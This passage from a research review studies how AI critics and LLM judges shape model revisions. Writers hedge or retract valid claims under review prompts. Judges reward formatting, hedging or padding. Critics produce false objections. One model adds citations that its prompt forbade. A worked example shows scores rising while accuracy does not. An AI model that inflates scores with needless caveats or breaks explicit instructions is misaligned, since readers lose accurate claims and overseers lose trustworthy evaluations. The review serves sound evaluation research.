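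In those runs, the prompt for polishing differed from the one for peer review in several ways. Liao therefore put the request into nine contexts that shared one template, which also told the model not to add results, numbers or citations. Six models took part in the first seven. This table gives the claims softened and retracted by four of them, in percent:

| Request | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6-astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
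|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 11 / 0.0 | 9 / 0.0 | 9 / 0.2 | 3 / 0.2 |
| Polish an internal report | 8 / 0.0 | 10 / 0.0 | 7 / 0.2 | 5 / 0.2 |
| Polish a conference submission | 10 / 0.0 | 11 / 0.2 | 11 / 0.0 | 7 / 0.2 |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 11 / 0.0 | 15 / 0.0 | 20 / 0.8 | 12 / 0.2 |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 18 / 0.2 | 29 / 0.2 | 33 / 6.0 | 15 / 0.2 |
| The same, with harsh reviewers | 17 / 0.2 | 27 / 0.0 | 33 / 5.8 | 14 / 0.6 |
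| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 18 / 0.6 | 30 / 0.8 | 33 / 9.5 | 15 / 1.1 |

The models responded much more to the prospect of criticism than to a prestigious audience. When the prompt mentioned a top conference but asked only for polishing, ungrounded qualifications were as common as in the originals, even for GPT-6-astra. Asking the model to maximise the chance of acceptance had a limited effect, although just as much was at stake for the author.

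The models added the most ungrounded qualifications when asked to address the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise. Even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some. At least 57 of these 72 rewrites by GPT-6-astra contained one, as did 35 of 70 by GPT-5.5 and 23 of 68 by Claude Opus 5.5. AI reviewers scored these rewrites higher than polished ones, but human readers found GPT-6-astra's harder to read.

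Softening rates were nearly the same for this request as for the more general mention of peer review. For GPT-6-astra, both were 33%. The number of added qualifications increased further with this request, as did the number of outright retractions by GPT-6-astra.

In the remaining two contexts, Liao did not mention criticism but told the model to make the paragraph scientifically accurate, or to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants. Liao ran these contexts later and with only three writers, but GPT's defensive writing appeared there too. Expected criticism is therefore the strongest trigger in the experiment, but any request to check the claims can have some of the same effect. The added caution is also harder to dismiss in these contexts, because a request for accuracy is a reason to look for overstated claims.

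GPT-6-astra can write defensively even when it has no text to revise. In a separate task, the models wrote paragraphs from fact sheets on 16 papers. The sheets included unfavourable results, and the prompt did not mention review. GPT-6-astra wrote 0.98 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words in discussions and 0.52 in analyses of results, while no other model exceeded 0.22 in either. A revision loop that uses GPT-6-astra as the writer may therefore start with a defensive first draft.

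### Three rounds of review and revision

In the review chains, the writer receives actual comments, although they come from the same model. Liao ran them with three GPT versions and Claude Opus 5.5, and ran control chains in which the model simply polished the paragraph three times. The labelling model compared every version with the authors' original, not with the previous round. Each cell below gives the ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, followed in brackets by the share of the authors' claims that the text retracted:

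| Chain and writer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, GPT-5.5 | 0.95 (10.8%) | 1.23 (14.5%) | 1.10 (10.2%) |
| Review, GPT-5.6-sol | 1.42 (18.3%) | 1.62 (24.3%) | 1.44 (19.1%) |
| Review, GPT-6-astra | 1.87 (25.3%) | 1.61 (21.4%) | 1.67 (17.4%) |
| Review, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.54 (1.2%) | 0.64 (2.5%) | 0.70 (4.6%) |
| Polish, GPT-5.6-sol | 0.07 (0.2%) | 0.07 (0.0%) | 0.03 (0.2%) |
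| Polish, GPT-6-astra | 0.04 (0.2%) | 0.02 (0.2%) | 0.03 (0.2%) |
| Polish, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 (0.6%) | 0.03 (0.2%) | 0.05 (0.2%) |

The polishing chains provide the control that the laptop experiment lacks. Three rounds of rewriting added almost no hedging, so repetition alone does not make these models hedge, but one round of review did. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol retracted 0.6% of the authors' claims when the prompt only mentioned peer review, and 10.8% and 18.3%, respectively, when they received review comments. One paper said that its network had better stability properties, and a revision reads "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties".

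The set-up causes some of this effect, because the critic has to find weaknesses and the writer may not add results. When the critic asks for evidence that the paragraph doesn't contain, the writer can only narrow the claim, admit the gap or leave the comment unanswered, whereas a human author might run another test. But Claude Opus 5.5 had the same restriction and retracted only 1.2% of the claims after the first round, so the restriction alone does not explain what the GPT versions did.

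The counts per paragraph kept rising even where the rates did not. GPT-5.6-sol's average paragraph went from 3.3 ungrounded qualifications after round one to 5.2 after round three. After round two, the average paragraph already had between 259 and 338 words, depending on the writer, compared with 128 in the originals. The state after round three is as follows, where ≈ marks values worked out from Liao's published rates:

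| Chain and writer | Words | Ungrounded per paragraph | Claims softened | Claims dropped | Claims kept or strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, GPT-5.5 | ≈345 | 3.8 | 28% | 27% | ≈35% |
| Review, GPT-5.6-sol | ≈360 | 5.2 | 24% | 30% | ≈27% |
| Review, GPT-6-astra | 312 | 5.2 | 25% | 30% | ≈28% |
| Review, Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈315 | 2.2 | 24% | 24% | ≈47% |
| Polish, GPT-5.6-sol | 117 | 0.0 | 11% | 0% | ≈89% |
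| Polish, GPT-6-astra | 114 | 0.0 | 7% | 0% | ≈93% |
| Polish, Claude Opus 5.5 | 112 | 0.1 | 8% | 2% | ≈90% |

The last column shows that after three rounds of review by GPT-5.6-sol or GPT-6-astra, little more than a quarter of the authors' claims remained at full strength, and the paragraphs were more than twice as long. After three rounds of polishing, about nine in ten claims remained at full strength.

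Between rounds one and three, GPT-6-astra's retractions fell from 25.3% to 17.4% of all claims, while the share of claims that had disappeared from the text rose from 8% to 30%. Claims that have disappeared can't count as retracted, so it is doubtful that the fall in retractions means the model restored some claims in later rounds.

Not every dropped claim is a sign of defensiveness. Liao read 12 of them from the later rounds. In about a third, the model had replaced the claim with a statement that the evidence did not establish it, or that the authors did not claim to be first. The model had removed about half while rewriting the passage as definitions and statements of scope, because the review had asked for precision. One or two were still in the text in different words, and the labelling model had missed them.

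### How much the writers differ

Claude Opus 5.5 is the clearest exception to the general pattern of retreat under criticism, but only a partial one. It wrote 0.05 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words when peer review was only mentioned, close to the authors' own rate. This rose to 0.54 after one round of review and 0.70 after three. By the end, it had softened about as many claims as the GPT versions and dropped nearly as many, but it rarely told the reader that a claim had not been shown.

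Claude's paragraphs more than doubled in length but contained fewer than half as many qualifications as GPT-6-astra's, so length and defensiveness do not simply rise together. In later rounds, Claude also added content that was not in the original, which is worse than adding a needless caveat. This content included citations to architectures published after the paper, although the prompt prohibited new citations.

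Agachan and colleagues report hedging for the pool as a whole, so the laptop experiment doesn't show which models hedge most. It suggests that the effect is not confined to the newest GPT models, since the pool came from five developers and its only GPT model was GPT-5.4. In Liao's single rewrites, GPT-5.4 added few ungrounded qualifications. The two results are compatible because softening a claim with "may" raises hedge density but does not by itself make the sentence an ungrounded qualification.

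For the same reason, the 53% increase in the laptop reports is not comparable with the much larger multiples in the review chains. The review chains also start from a rate so close to zero that almost any addition produces a very large multiple. A reader may miss two hedges in a thousand-word business report but will probably notice five ungrounded qualifications in one paragraph.

### Disclaimers remain uncounted

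Neither experiment counts safety disclaimers separately. They have no category in the word list for the laptop reports or among Liao's seven labels. A sentence such as "I am an AI model, so please confirm these figures with the library" contains none of the hedges on the word list, so it would slightly lower the hedge density by adding words. The closest thing to a disclaimer in the review chains is a statement that the authors do not claim to be first, but that is about the content of a particular paper and is not stock advice to the reader.

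Disclaimers would also be hard to find in texts on these subjects. A model has little reason to recommend a doctor or a lawyer in a report on gaming laptops or a paragraph about machine translation. Testing whether criticism adds such advice would require running the loop on medical, legal or financial answers and counting the disclaimers in every draft. The results would depend heavily on the critic's instructions, since criticism focused on safety might well include a request for a disclaimer.

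## Which features of style do critics reward?

AI reviewers reward qualifications when they check whether a paragraph's claims match its evidence, but judges that check whether an answer is correct usually mark hedged answers down. Among other features of style, judges reward lists and formatting most consistently. Some older judges rewarded padding, but the newest ones penalize it.

Most of this evidence comes from LLM judges that score a text or choose between two. The critic in a self-revision loop also writes comments that the writer responds to, so a judge's preferences are only indirect evidence of what a critic would write.

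### Deleting only the qualifications

To find out whether AI reviewers like the qualifications that models add to research papers, Liao and colleagues first compared two rewrites of each paragraph by the same model. One only polished the text, and the other addressed the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reviewed every version without knowing where it came from. They scored its soundness, contribution, clarity and overall quality from 1 to 10 and listed up to three weaknesses. This is how the results changed from the polished version to the one that addressed reviewers' concerns:

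| Writer | Overall score | Soundness | Complaints of overclaiming, per review | Complaints of too much caution, per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +1.29 | +1.49 | −0.24 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | +0.99 | +1.20 | −0.19 | +0.06 |
| GPT-6-astra | +1.22 | +1.84 | −0.42 | +0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.69 | +0.67 | −0.02 | +0.02 |

The instructions explain part of the rise in soundness. Reviewers were told to judge whether the claims were "supported by and appropriately matched to the evidence the paragraph presents", so a reviewer that follows the instructions should reward a claim narrowed to fit the evidence. But reviewers also scored GPT rewrites above the polished versions even when they criticised the rewrites as overly cautious. Those reviews gave the rewrites an average of 6.50 to 6.79 overall, depending on the writer, compared with 5.72 to 5.81 for the polished versions. Claude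 Opus 5.5's scores rose with almost no change in complaints about overclaiming, so the reviewers must have liked something else about its rewrites.

The two rewrites differ in more than their qualifications, so Liao and colleagues then made a narrower comparison. They had Grok 4.7, which wrote none of the reviews, delete only the qualifying part of each sentence that the labelling model had marked as ungrounded. In 143 of the 144 cases, every word of the shortened paragraph also appeared in the original rewrite. Both reviewer models gave the shortened versions lower marks on all four measures. The average score fell by 0.82 points for overall quality and by 1.12 for soundness, although human annotators had found most of the qualifications they checked redundant.

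The main problem with this test is that deleting the qualifications also shortened the paragraphs, by 17% to 23% on average depending on the writer, and may have removed useful content. The overall score fell by 0.41 where Grok removed less than 15% of the words, by 0.82 where it removed 15% to 23%, and by 1.24 where it removed more. The paragraphs that lost the most words may have scored worse because they lost more qualifications that the reviewers liked, or because they lost more content. The experiment has no control that deletes the same number of words from other sentences, which would have helped to separate these explanations. The drop of 0.41 in the paragraphs that lost the fewest words suggests that the qualifications themselves raise the score, though the average drop of 0.82 may overstate by how much.

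The reviewers' comments matter as much in a revision loop as their scores. The reviewers complained that the shortened versions made broad claims or did not discuss their limitations. A writer that received these comments would probably put the qualifications back in the next round.

### Human readers found the same rewrites harder

Four senior doctoral students in computer science read GPT-6-astra's rewrites of 20 paragraphs that analysed or discussed results. Each student read ten polished versions and ten that addressed reviewers' concerns, and never saw both versions of the same paragraph. Their average ratings were:

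| Rating | Polished | Addresses reviewers' concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1 to 7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Flow of the argument (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 5.25 |
| Effort needed to understand it (1 to 7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| Ease of identifying the main claim (1 to 7) | 6.10 | 5.78 |
| How certain the authors seem (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The students and the AI reviewers disagreed most directly about clarity. The AI reviewers rated how easily a reader could tell what the authors found and claimed. For GPT-6-astra, Claude Sonnet 5's average rating was 5.35 for the polished versions and 6.96 for the others, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's was 7.64 for the polished versions and 8.47 for the others. The students found the main claim slightly harder to identify in the versions the AI reviewers rated clearer.

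The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the extra effort didn't stop them from understanding the basic content. They did not rate soundness, and they might have agreed with the AI reviewers about that. They also read only complete rewrites, not the versions from which Grok had removed the qualifications, so something other than the qualifications could have made the rewrites harder to read. With only four readers, the result is weak evidence about readers in general.

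### Judges that mark uncertainty down

Experiments on question answering point the other way. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test of whether judges mark an answer differently when only its expressed confidence changes. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark, which may contain a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The phrase doesn't affect whether the answer is correct, so a good judge should ignore it. Here is the share of correct answers that five judges, all now out of date, accepted:

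| Judge | No phrase | Phrase expressing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

These results are for answers written by GPT-4. With answers from a second system, GPT-4o lost 6.6 points instead of 19.0. GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge that became more lenient towards GPT-4's uncertain answers. Human judges marked 100 of the answers and were right 87.3% of the time without the phrases and 87.0% with them.

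Expressions of uncertainty could also reverse a judge's ranking of two models. Llama 3 70B preferred a stronger GPT model's answers to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the experimenters added such expressions to the stronger model's answers. These phrases had barely affected the same judge when it had a reference answer, so it may have relied more on tone without one. GPT-4o, however, did better without a reference. When it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, uncertainty in the right one reduced its accuracy by only 5 points.

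Newer reward models also penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models, which give each answer a single score and help to train other language models. On four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions, the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer contained a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". All five also preferred plainly stated wrong answers to hedged ones. This second result is more worrying because a model that hedges a wrong answer is better calibrated than one that states it with confidence.

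Assertive wording had less effect on general-purpose models from 2025 when they served as judges. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that humans had ranked, made the worse answer more assertive and toned down any assertiveness in the better one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then misjudged 5.9% of the pairs it had originally judged correctly. The figure was 9.0% for Kimi K2, 10.3% for o4-mini, 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 35.3% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

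These percentages probably overstate the effect, since some verdicts would change after any rewording. Across the twelve kinds of change in the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times, but from wrong to right 291 times.

### What the judge has to decide

The conflict looks smaller given that each judge has a different task. In the library example, a reviewer that compares the claims with two monthly totals has a reason to reward the sentence "The figures suggest a link but do not establish a cause." The same sentence is irrelevant to a judge that only has to check whether visits rose, and that judge may treat its doubtful tone as a sign of a wrong answer. For a judge of concision, the sentence adds eleven unnecessary words. The panel in the laptop experiment gave the more hedged reports lower marks for conciseness.

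A judge that looks for false claims also gives models a reason to hedge, because it is hard to call "possibly a dog" false. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, guards against this by penalizing excess hedges. Longer descriptions are allowed more hedges, but each hedge above the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five excess hedges reduce it to about 61% of its original value.

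The experiments differ in more than the question the judge was asked. The phrases in EMBER express doubt about a whole answer, whereas those in the research paragraphs limit what follows from a result. The judges also differ in age and type. The judge's question is still the most plausible explanation, but none of these experiments tests it directly by having one judge assess the same hedged text under different questions.

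The critic's task may matter as much as the choice of model. A critic that looks for unsupported claims would encourage hedging, while one that checks answers would discourage even justified hedging.

### Length

Whether judges prefer longer text depends on the model and on what the extra words add. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o lengthen answers to 100 chatbot questions while changing nothing else. They then had it shorten each longer answer, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, but human raters preferred it 33.7% of the time.

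Length is hard to vary on its own. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a length difference, the longer answer about exercise also adds specific details, technical terms and the hedge "may". The reward models could have responded to any of these.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, padded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without changing their content, and also compared formatted text with plain prose. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other version, so 0 means no preference:

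| Judge | Longer over shorter | Formatted over plain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version slightly more often. But when Soumik cut answers off partway, all five judges chose the longer, complete answer at least 88% of the time.

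The newest judges penalize padding more than earlier ones did. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, added redundant phrases to the better of two answers to mathematics and science questions. They counted a judge as biased if the padding clearly changed more than 5% of its verdicts, beyond those that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. By this standard, all five of the 2026 judges (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol) penalized the better answer for its padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it.

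All the judges had instructions to ignore length. But the better answer was better because it was clearer and more coherent, and padding may have reduced that advantage. If so, changing the verdict could be reasonable. No human compared these padded answers.

Length can outweigh correctness when reward models score text. Fein and colleagues lengthened correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model was no better than chance at telling correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it often chose the correct solution once it had been lengthened. Several newer reward models too often preferred short wrong solutions to long correct ones. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

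A revision loop often adds more than padding. The new text may define a term, add a caveat or state the scope, so a critic can penalize repetition and still reward a longer draft.

The padding tests also make it less likely that the AI reviewers marked down the shortened research paragraphs only because they were short. The scores given by Claude Sonnet 5 fell more than those given by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 was not in either padding test, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both tended to favour the version without padding. Comparing paragraphs of equal length would be a better check.

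### Structure

Judges reward lists and formatting more consistently than any other feature covered here. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose the more structured of two answers 89.5% of the time. In Soumik's comparison, four of the five judges clearly preferred text with markdown (simple codes for headings, lists and bold type) to plain prose with the same content. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to neutral.

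Results conflict on whether people like formatting as much as models do. The raters Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited liked structure about as much as the reward models did. But the two people who read 30 of Soumik's pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. Both samples were small, and the texts differed. Readers may welcome a list in a reply to a quick question but find it annoying in an explanation, so it is unclear how far judges overrate formatting in general.

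Formatting can lead a judge to prefer a worse answer. When Zhou and colleagues added attractive formatting to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, the four general-purpose judges from 2025 no longer got right between 12% and 22% of the comparisons they had originally judged correctly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share was 22.1%, more than for any of the other eleven changes in the test.

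### Detail

AI reviewers ask for more detail however the text is written. Missing detail, such as numbers, statistical tests, baselines or definitions, was the most common complaint in the reviews that Liao and colleagues collected. It came up 0.85 to 0.93 times per review for every writer and both kinds of rewrite. Revising to address reviewers' concerns barely reduced these complaints, probably because the writers were not allowed to add results or numbers.

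A critic that asks for detail won't necessarily accept whatever detail is added. Zhou and colleagues added specific figures and complex terms to the worse answer and removed them from the better one. Kimi K2 lost only 1.4% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.7%, o4-mini 5.6% and DeepSeek-R1 10.0%. Weaker judges lost far more, with GPT-3.5 Turbo losing 45.5% and Auto-J-13B, an older model trained specifically for judging, losing 75.1%. The test changes detail and terminology together, so it can't separate their effects.

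Models that judge answers about images seem more vulnerable. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that they were right more than 65% of the time on one set of answer pairs, where the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases. When the experimenters raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that always picked the more informative answer would score nearly the same, with 68% on the first set and 50% on the second. The test uses existing answers without rewriting them, so the more informative answers may also differ from the others in other ways.

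Some signs of detail make critics favor an answer less. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. When the better answer included an invented citation, the accuracy of a typical model fell from 66% to 41%. Some of the citations were implausible, so distrusting them may have been sensible.

None of these experiments measured whether humans prefer an answer with more detail when everything else stays the same.

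### Technical vocabulary

The reward models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues penalised jargon much less than human raters did. The models chose the more technical version of an answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for humans, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

Their training data may be part of the reason. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, human annotators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. The raters in the experiment were also not specialists in the questions' subjects, and experts reading about their own field might well prefer the technical version.

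A critic with these preferences would be unlikely to recommend adding or removing technical terms. These are 2025 results for reward models, and judges from late 2026 may behave differently.

### Vagueness

To test vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o write two versions of answers to research questions, mostly about language processing. The vague version mentioned many aspects of the subject without explaining any, while the specific version explained one in more depth at about the same length. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also served as judges, and their choices differed most from people's on vagueness and length.

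The human judgments on vagueness came from three of the paper's authors, because the questions required expertise. They may have been more alert to vagueness than ordinary readers. The vague answers also cover more topics and can look better organised. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, while the specific one is mostly continuous prose. The models' apparent preference for vagueness could therefore partly be a preference for coverage or structure.

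A claim can be vague without being hedged. "Exercise supports health" is so general that it is hard to prove wrong. A writer trying to avoid criticism could make claims vaguer without adding hedges, and counting words from a hedging lexicon would not detect the change.

### Direction and strength of the evidence

The ratings in the last column depend on how well the experiments isolate the feature, how recent the judges are and whether humans assessed the same texts.

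| Feature | What judges do | Human preference | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications, when judging whether claims match the evidence | Reward them; deleting them lowers the overall score by 0.82 out of 10 | Four readers found the qualified rewrites harder to read | Moderate: 2026 judges, but deletion also shortens the text |
| Expressions of uncertainty, when judging whether an answer is correct | Usually punish them | Almost no effect on human verdicts | Strong for reward models and older judges, limited for the newest judges |
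| Padding | Some older judges reward it; all five judges from 2026 punish it | Longer version chosen 33.7% of the time | Strong that it affects verdicts, but the direction depends on the model |
| Lists and formatting | Usually reward them | Close to the models' preference in one test, much weaker in another | Strong for judges up to 2025 |
| Specific detail | AI reviewers ask for it; strong text judges rarely fall for misleading detail | Not measured separately | Weak: the tests combine detail with other features |
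| Technical vocabulary | Roughly neutral | Technical version chosen 20.9% of the time | Weak: one test of reward models from 2025 |
| Vagueness | Reward models choose it about 61% of the time | Three expert raters often disagreed with the models | Weak: vague answers also differed in coverage and structure |

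## Why does criticism lead to qualification instead of correction?

The best-supported explanation is that a critic asked for weaknesses nearly always finds some, and a writer with no new information can't check whether they are real, so it softens the claim or adds a caveat. The writer and critic may also tend to miss the same errors, though most of the evidence for this comes from old or small models. Explanations based on how developers train the models remain conjecture.

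### Critics supply faults on request

To find out what a second review adds, Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, used 30 texts with five planted errors each: ten code modules, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each text once, or a new session reviewed the same text again with varying information about the first review. Any finding that matched no planted error counted as a false positive. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the share of planted errors found and falls with false or repeated findings. These are the averages per text, with both reviews combined:

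| What the second reviewer saw | Planted errors found | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| The text and the first reviewer's questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| The text, the questions and an author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Only the text | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

A single review produced about two false positives for every planted error it found. A second reviewer that saw the questions and answers found 0.37 more planted errors on average and added 3.24 false positives, about nine for each new error. In half of the texts, it found no new planted errors.

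Claude seems to return a full list of findings whenever it is asked for a review. This is a simpler explanation than Song's "false positive pressure", the idea that the reviewer makes up findings because the real errors have run out and it still has to report something. The real errors had not run out, because the first review missed almost half of them. And the reviewer that saw only the text added 4.47 false positives, nearly as many as a first review, even though it could not know that an earlier review existed.

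Nobody revised the texts between reviews, so the experiment doesn't show what happens as a writer fixes the errors. Some of the false positives may also be real flaws that nobody planted. Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and found no real errors, but in other studies apparent false alarms have often turned out to be valid. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 criticisms that matched no limitation recorded for the paper being criticized, and judged that 67 were not strictly mistaken. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), where judges compared answers with source passages, none of 25 apparent false alarms was clearly a false alarm, and 22 pointed to a different error.

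The result also needs replication. In a later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) audited records from another experiment on the same texts and excluded one run whose findings may not have been unedited model output. The audit did not cover the repeated-review sessions, but Song no longer relies on the conclusions of the earlier reports. A small code-review experiment in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) had contrary results. A second pass lost none of the first pass's findings, and the scorer rejected none of the 178 claims in one two-pass set-up. The experiment had only eight cases, and none of the differences between set-ups was statistically significant.

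Strong AI reviewers may not need to invent many objections. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning, including copies without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the clear-cut objections to those copies were false, according to model judges and automated checks. But among mathematical objections, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

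A critic with a low error rate can still raise many objections. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the 15 unaltered machine-learning papers, almost nine per paper, and only 12 were clearly false. A critic can apparently find enough valid or arguable objections to an ordinary paper to keep a revision loop going for several rounds. If the writer can't resolve a valid objection, the objection has much the same effect as an invented one.

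The form of the request also affects how many faults a critic finds. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether programs met their requirements. This is how often three models, all since replaced, rejected correct programs from one benchmark:

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
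| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |

Asking the models to propose a fix was apparently enough to make them reject correct code. The prompt asked for the verdict first, so writing the explanation probably did not cause the rejections. Across all five models in the study, 48% of the explanations for false rejections claimed a logic error and 14% cited a requirement that the task did not contain. A critic in a revision loop usually has to explain its objections and suggest changes, and requests of this kind produced the most false rejections in the study.

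*RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports a similar problem in newer models that review hardware code, which rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct code. When these models flagged a faulty module, their explanations named the real defect 94% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, however, flagged 74% of the faulty modules but explained only 41% correctly, so some of its correct verdicts came from rejecting most of the code it reviewed.

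### Writers can't correct what they can't check

Suppose a critic of the library paragraph asks whether visits rise every March. The notes cover only one year, so the writer can't answer the question, but it can qualify, delete or expand the claim. If the critic instead points out that a percentage doesn't match the monthly totals, the writer has everything it needs to correct the mistake.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-4's attempt to translate a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 wrote about four rats that had developed diabetes. After two rounds of its own feedback, the translation still described diabetic rats, and the main change was that the speaker "elaborated" instead of "added". GPT-4 raised its score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0, but the human score stayed at −11.

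In another run, the feedback came from a separate model that had access to the correct translation, which a critic in an ordinary loop does not. The feedback gave GPT-4 the location, type and severity of each error, but not the right words. GPT-4 then corrected the animals, their age and their health, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. All three models that received such feedback improved steadily over five rounds on an automatic measure of translation quality.

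Missing evidence limits how a model can revise, but doesn't determine whether the model adds or removes hedges. *Paper Pilot* (2026) tested two models by giving them suitably hedged paragraphs, the underlying data, and a request to make the paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". Even under rules meant to keep the text faithful to the data, one model removed hedges in 29 instances and the other in 11. The test was preliminary and used invented material, but it suggests that a request to be compelling can push a model towards overstatement.

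*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that when models gave up a claim that a user disputed, they withdrew it more often than they replaced it. They may have had nothing to replace it with, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. Usually, though, the models kept the disputed claim, in 58.7% of responses with an apology and 68.1% of those without one.

### A scoring example

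A critic that always objects and a writer that can't check facts are enough to make a score rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a 200-word report makes ten claims, eight of them true. The critic, which also can't check facts, gives the report 50 points. Each round, it raises three objections and adds four points for each one the writer answers. The writer has no sources. It answers each objection with a 15-word caveat and leaves the ten claims unchanged.

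If the critic also deducts *k* points for each added word, the score after round *t* is

$$S_t = 50 + 3t(4 - 15k)$$

In the basic case, *k* is zero. The table compares it with two variants that each change one assumption. In the first, the critic can check facts. It still raises three objections a round, but it objects to any false claims first and supplies the correct facts, which the writer swaps in without adding words. In the second, the critic can't check facts but deducts 0.3 points per added word.

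| Critic | Measure | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't check facts | Score | 50 | 62 | 74 | 86 |
| | Words | 200 | 245 | 290 | 335 |
| | True claims | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Can check facts | Score | 50 | 62 | 74 | 86 |
| | Words | 200 | 215 | 260 | 305 |
| | True claims | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deducts 0.3 points per added word | Score | 50 | 48.5 | 47 | 45.5 |
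| | Words | 200 | 245 | 290 | 335 |
| | True claims | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the basic case, the score rises by 36 points and the text grows by two thirds, but two claims are still false. The fact checker gets both corrected in the first round, but its scores match those of the critic that can't check anything, so the scores alone don't show which loop corrected the report. The text also keeps growing after the last error is gone, because the critic still has to raise three objections.

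Deducting points for each word has the opposite effect. If the deduction is more than 4/15 of a point per word (about 0.27), adding a 15-word caveat that gains 4 points lowers the total score. A loop that kept only higher-scoring drafts would then keep the original, including its two false claims.

The writer could also get around the length deduction by replacing long caveats with short hedges. Adding "may" loses the writer 0.3 points but still earns four if the critic accepts it as an answer to the criticism. Hedging also rose without much extra length in the laptop reports, even though length wasn't penalized there.

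The least realistic assumption is that the critic gives credit for every answer. A real critic may reject a weak caveat or complain about the length. But the AI reviewers in the experiment by Liao and colleagues gave qualified paragraphs higher scores, so the assumption exaggerates a real tendency.

### Do the writer and critic share blind spots?

If a model doesn't notice an error while writing, it may not notice it while reviewing either. Xu and colleagues measured a related problem that they call self-bias, the amount by which a model overrates its own work:

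$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat{\theta}_i]-\theta_i\right)$$

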